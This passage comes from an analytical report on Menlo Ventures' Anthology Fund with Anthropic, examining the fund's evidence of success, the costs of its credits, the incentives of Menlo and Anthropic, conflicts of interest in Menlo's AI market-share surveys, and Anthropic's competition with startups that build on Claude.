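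Menlo's money could account for much of that difference. In the second quarter of 2025, Menlo led rounds or invested again in Goodfire, OpenRouter, Wispr Flow and other companies it did not name. If Das counted those rounds as graduations, a high rate would partly show that Menlo was following its plan. Goodfire's Series B is better evidence of outside demand because B Capital led it. However, B Capital was already a shareholder, and the round came after Das made his claim.

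Selection is another problem. Menlo accepted fewer than one in a hundred applicants, and some of its companies were well established before it invested. Graphite, for example, already had hundreds of business customers. Companies like these would raise money more often than average even without the fund's help. The claim may therefore be true but reflect Menlo's ability to choose companies rather than the value of the credits or the access to Anthropic. A fairer test would compare the portfolio with AI startups that similar firms backed at the same stage and in the same year, and count only rounds led by a new investor.

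The fund's financial returns would be more informative, but Menlo has not published them. Renbarger obtained performance figures for Menlo's funds going back to 2012 but could not get the Anthology Fund's. The results of the larger funds are a poor substitute. Fund XVI, which supplies part of the Anthology money, also holds shares in Anthropic, which has grown so much in value that the fund could do extremely well even if every Anthology startup failed.

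There are some good signs, though the gains are still only on paper. Renbarger lists Wispr, the maker of Wispr Flow, among the Menlo investments whose value has risen sharply, and Goodfire's valuation passed $1 billion within two years of its founding.

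## What Anthropic, Menlo and the startups gain, and where their interests conflict

Anthropic owns no shares in the Anthology startups, so it makes money from them only if they pay to use Claude. The free credits make it cheap to build a first product on Claude. Anthropic's developer relations staff also help in quarterly sessions "designed to optimize their use of Claude", according to FinTech Futures' *Menlo Ventures and Anthropic Launch $100M Anthology Fund to Accelerate AI Innovation*. By the time the credits run out, a startup would need extra work to switch models. If it wins customers, their requests go to Claude, so its bill grows with its sales.

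Anthropic also learns where its models fail. A startup that uses them to read medical charts or tax returns every day will find errors that Anthropic's staff might never see, and it has good reason to report them.

Young companies can become big customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts venture-backed startups whose products run on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models among the heaviest spenders on AI. Ramp, which handles payments for more than 70,000 American businesses, found that venture-backed startups spend $76 per employee per month on AI, over ten times as much as companies owned by private equity firms. Xu's Chinese article *The Cracks in the AI Trade Widen* reports that figure and two others that show how much Anthropic's revenue depends on a few customers. Two unnamed customers supplied almost a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to its prospectus, and the data firm YipitData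 estimates that the top 1 percent of customers supplied 46 percent in August 2026.

A startup program could pay off for Anthropic much as a venture fund does. Most of the companies will never spend much with Anthropic, but one that grows as fast as Cursor did would cover the program's cost many times over.

That cost is tiny for Anthropic. At the $25,000 promised at the launch, credits for 60 companies come to $1.5 million at list price, or $1.8 million at the later rate of $30,000. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $1.5 million about every 12 minutes. Providing the credits costs Anthropic less than their list price. It made $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power that quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026), and at that ratio $1.5 million of usage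 takes about $0.9 million of computing. The hours that engineers and executives spend with founders may well cost more than the credits.

One startup paying Anthropic $150,000 a month would match the list price of all the credits within a year. Anthropic has not published what the Anthology companies pay it, but a total would overstate the fund's effect because Graphite was running its reviewer on Claude before Menlo invested, and some of the others would have chosen Claude without any credits.

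### What Menlo gains

In its slides for the Washington State Investment Board, Menlo Ventures said the fund gives it early access to strong teams "who quickly become expensive seeds", a better reputation in AI that attracts more founders, and a higher success rate in contested deals because of Anthropic's name. Menlo gave no figures for these benefits.

Wispr is the best evidence for the first benefit. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Menlo backed the dictation company through the Anthology Fund and then put $100 million into it within about a year, as much as Menlo had reserved for the entire program. The same article describes the fund as an "early-warning system" that shows Menlo which AI products are catching on. The benefit of Anthropic's name is plausible but harder to check, because outsiders rarely learn which firms lost a deal or why a founder turned them down.

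All of this is small compared with Menlo's stake in Anthropic, which went public on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* (2026), a Reuters report in VCCircle, states that Menlo invested more than $1 billion for nearly 1.5 percent of the company, a holding worth over $20 billion at the listing. CNBC's figure, which Dina repeats, is about $25 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. The gap probably comes from different ways of counting Anthropic's shares. Much of the gain belongs to Menlo's limited partners.

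On either figure, a 1 percent change in Anthropic's share price moves the value of Menlo's holding by at least $200 million, twice the Anthology budget. Menlo therefore has a reason to want its startups to buy from Anthropic even when another model would suit them better.

Menlo has only a weak incentive to keep any single startup on Claude. At the listing, investors valued Anthropic at about 18 times its annualized revenue of $81 billion. Suppose a startup spends $10 million a year on Claude. If investors valued that revenue at the same multiple, it would add about $185 million to Anthropic's value, and Menlo's share would be under $3 million. If the startup is worth $100 million and Menlo owns its target of 15 percent, that stake is worth $15 million. Menlo would be foolish to damage a $15 million stake for a gain of less than $3 million. Its investments in OpenRouter and Prime Intellect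 also suggest that it doesn't try to keep founders on Claude.

Critics of the AI boom also worry about circular funding. Xu gives the example of Coatue, an investment firm that co-led a $2.3 billion round for Cursor in November 2025 and a $30 billion round for Anthropic three months later. Cursor spends some of Coatue's money on Claude, which adds to Anthropic's revenue and supports the value of Coatue's Anthropic shares. Menlo's money can circulate the same way through the Anthology Fund, but the amounts are too small to matter. If the startups had spent the entire $100 million on Claude in one year, it would have been about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026.

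### Menlo's surveys of the AI market

The conflict is more serious in Menlo's research. Menlo publishes regular reports on which AI companies businesses buy from, and journalists and other companies use them widely. In slides for the Washington board, Menlo boasted that its July 2025 report was the top search result for "llm market share" and that more than 250 websites had cited it. It presented the research, its stake in Anthropic and the Anthology Fund as parts of one strategy "to Win in AI".

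Menlo's latest report, *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published on November 3, 2026, estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on language model APIs, up from 40 percent a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. Menlo's earlier reports put Anthropic's share at 24 percent in late 2024 and 32 percent in July 2025, when the company first passed OpenAI.

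The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at American businesses between September 8 and 26, according to the Chinese article *Global Enterprise AI Spending Reaches $176.8 Billion* (Yue, 2026). Using an outside pollster is better than having an investor question its own contacts. The respondents oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending, the Chinese news agency Cailian reported in *Anthropic Investor: Nearly 90 Percent of US Companies' Open-Source Spending Goes to Chinese Firms* (2026). That averages over $10 million each, so if Menlo weights answers by spending, a few very large buyers could shift the shares by several points.

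The sample also changed. Menlo surveyed 150 technical leaders at AI startups and large companies for the July 2025 report, according to its *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), so part of the change between the two reports could come from asking different people.

Menlo discloses its interest, but not prominently. In the new report, an asterisk follows the names of Anthropic and OpenRouter, apparently to mark companies that Menlo has backed. Menlo has done this since at least the 2024 edition, which Willison (2024) quotes with the same asterisk. Readers who find the 55 percent figure in a news story or search result won't see the asterisk. Those who do see it can't learn from it that Menlo's holding is worth more than $20 billion, or that three of the report's four authors (Tim Tully, Joff Redfern and Deedy Das) are on the Anthology investment team.

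The report came out 16 days before Anthropic's shares began trading, when a figure like 55 percent was especially useful to Anthropic. The timing may be a coincidence, since Menlo published its previous annual reports in November and December.

A survey for another investor, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, produced nearly the opposite result. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest public companies and found that OpenAI had about 56 percent of those companies' spending on models. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* pointed out, so each firm's survey put a company it owns shares in comfortably ahead.

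The two firms' results could differ without either having cheated, because they asked different people different questions eight months apart, in a market that was changing quickly. Two sources without a known stake in either company also disagree. Ramp's payment records put Anthropic slightly ahead in the number of paying businesses, according to the Chinese article *Anthropic Leads the US Enterprise AI Market* (Fang, 2026). But when VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly use to run AI agents, Anthropic came well behind OpenAI and Google (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

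| Source | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Share of business API spending, September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| The Decoder | Share of model spending that technology chiefs expected for 2026 | 18% | 53% | 18% |
| Fang | Share of US businesses that pay the company, August 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% | not given |
| Marshall | Share naming its agent platform as their main one, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% |

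Anthropic's lead in API spending is probably real. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* also put it first in revenue from tokens in July 2026. Anthropic charges more than its competitors, so it can lead in revenue while trailing in usage. The size of the lead is much less certain, and the 55 percent figure is best treated as an interested party's estimate.

### Anthropic as supplier and competitor

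Anthropic sells models to startups and also sells finished products, some of which compete with theirs. This matters most in coding. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in 2025, does much the same job as the coding agent made by All Hands AI, an Anthology company. All Hands can at least run its agent on other models.

Graphite has a similar problem in code review. Anthropic now offers Claude Security, which searches a company's code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes, according to the research firm Sacra. It partly overlaps with Graphite's reviewer, though Claude Security examines existing code and Graphite examines proposed changes. By the time Cursor bought Graphite in December 2025, Claude Code was also competing with Cursor.

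According to Menlo's own figures, sales of the AI labs' coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion. Independent companies' share of the market fell from about 77 percent to 29 percent, though Menlo describes them as growing "alongside the labs", which is true in dollars. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reported that two companies hold most of the remaining 71 percent and that one of them is far ahead.

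An independent startup that builds on Claude also has a cost disadvantage, because it pays Anthropic's price for each request while Anthropic pays only for the computing. Computing came to about 58 cents per dollar of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic can charge less for a similar product and still cover its computing bill. The startup can respond by using cheaper models for easy tasks, which is harder for Anthropic because its business is selling Claude.

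In July 2025, Das responded on TBPN to the worry about competition by pointing to markets that are too small for the AI labs. His argument makes sense because a product with $100 million in annual sales would add about 0.1 percent to Anthropic's revenue, while a startup with the same sales could be worth $1 billion or more and be one of Menlo's best investments. Software for radiologists or bank compliance officers also takes specialist knowledge and a sales force that knows the customers.

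His argument doesn't apply to companies in coding, the largest market for AI applications. It may also weaken over time, because a market is too small only if entering it costs more than it is worth, and AI is making software cheaper to build. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If that works, Anthropic could afford to enter much smaller markets than it does now.

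This makes sharing information within the fund delicate. Menlo offers founders early access to Anthropic's product plans, which is most valuable to a company that Anthropic might compete with. A founder who learns that Anthropic will release a feature in three months can stop building it and work on something else. In return, founders describe what their customers want and where Claude falls short, and they show their progress at demo days. When the fund launched, the planned hosts of these demo days included Mike Krieger, whose job as chief product officer was to decide what Anthropic should build.

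Menlo and Anthropic have published no rules on how Anthropic may use what it hears from founders. There is no evidence that it has copied an Anthology company, and coding agents and security scanners are such obvious products that it had little need for a founder to suggest them. The exchange looks favorable for a startup in healthcare or tax, because Anthropic is unlikely to build the same thing soon. A founder who makes tools for programmers has more reason to be careful about what to show, though Anthropic can already see from its billing records how fast a customer's use of Claude is growing.

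### Other startup programs at Anthropic and OpenAI

Founders can get similar help from Anthropic without taking Menlo's money. Anthropic runs a program for startups through several venture capital firms, offering free credits, invitations to events and the highest usage limits available to the public. The firms invest from their own funds and own the shares, so Anthropic again takes no stake. The program has no advertised total, and Anthology mainly adds Menlo's $100 million and closer contact with Anthropic's leaders.

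Anthropic names both Graphite and Code Rabbit, which compete in AI code review, among the startups that build with Claude. Anthropic earns money from both, so it doesn't need to favor either. Menlo had a reason to favor Graphite because it owned shares in that company but not in Code Rabbit.

Unlike the Anthology Fund, the OpenAI Startup Fund is a legally separate fund, and OpenAI manages it rather than an outside firm. OpenAI announced it in 2021 with $100 million from Microsoft and other partners and none of its own money. The fund holds the shares on behalf of its investors. It also raised $10 million, $15 million and $5 million through special purpose vehicles between February and May 2024, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Startup Fund Secures Additional $5 Million in Latest Funding Round* (2024).

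Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had legal control of that fund until early 2024, rather than the company itself. He then passed control to Ian Hathaway, who had been managing it. Anthropic avoided that problem by having Menlo provide the money and hold the startups' shares, but it gave up any profit from those shares. Press reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's second startup fund at $400 million, four times what Menlo set aside for Anthology.
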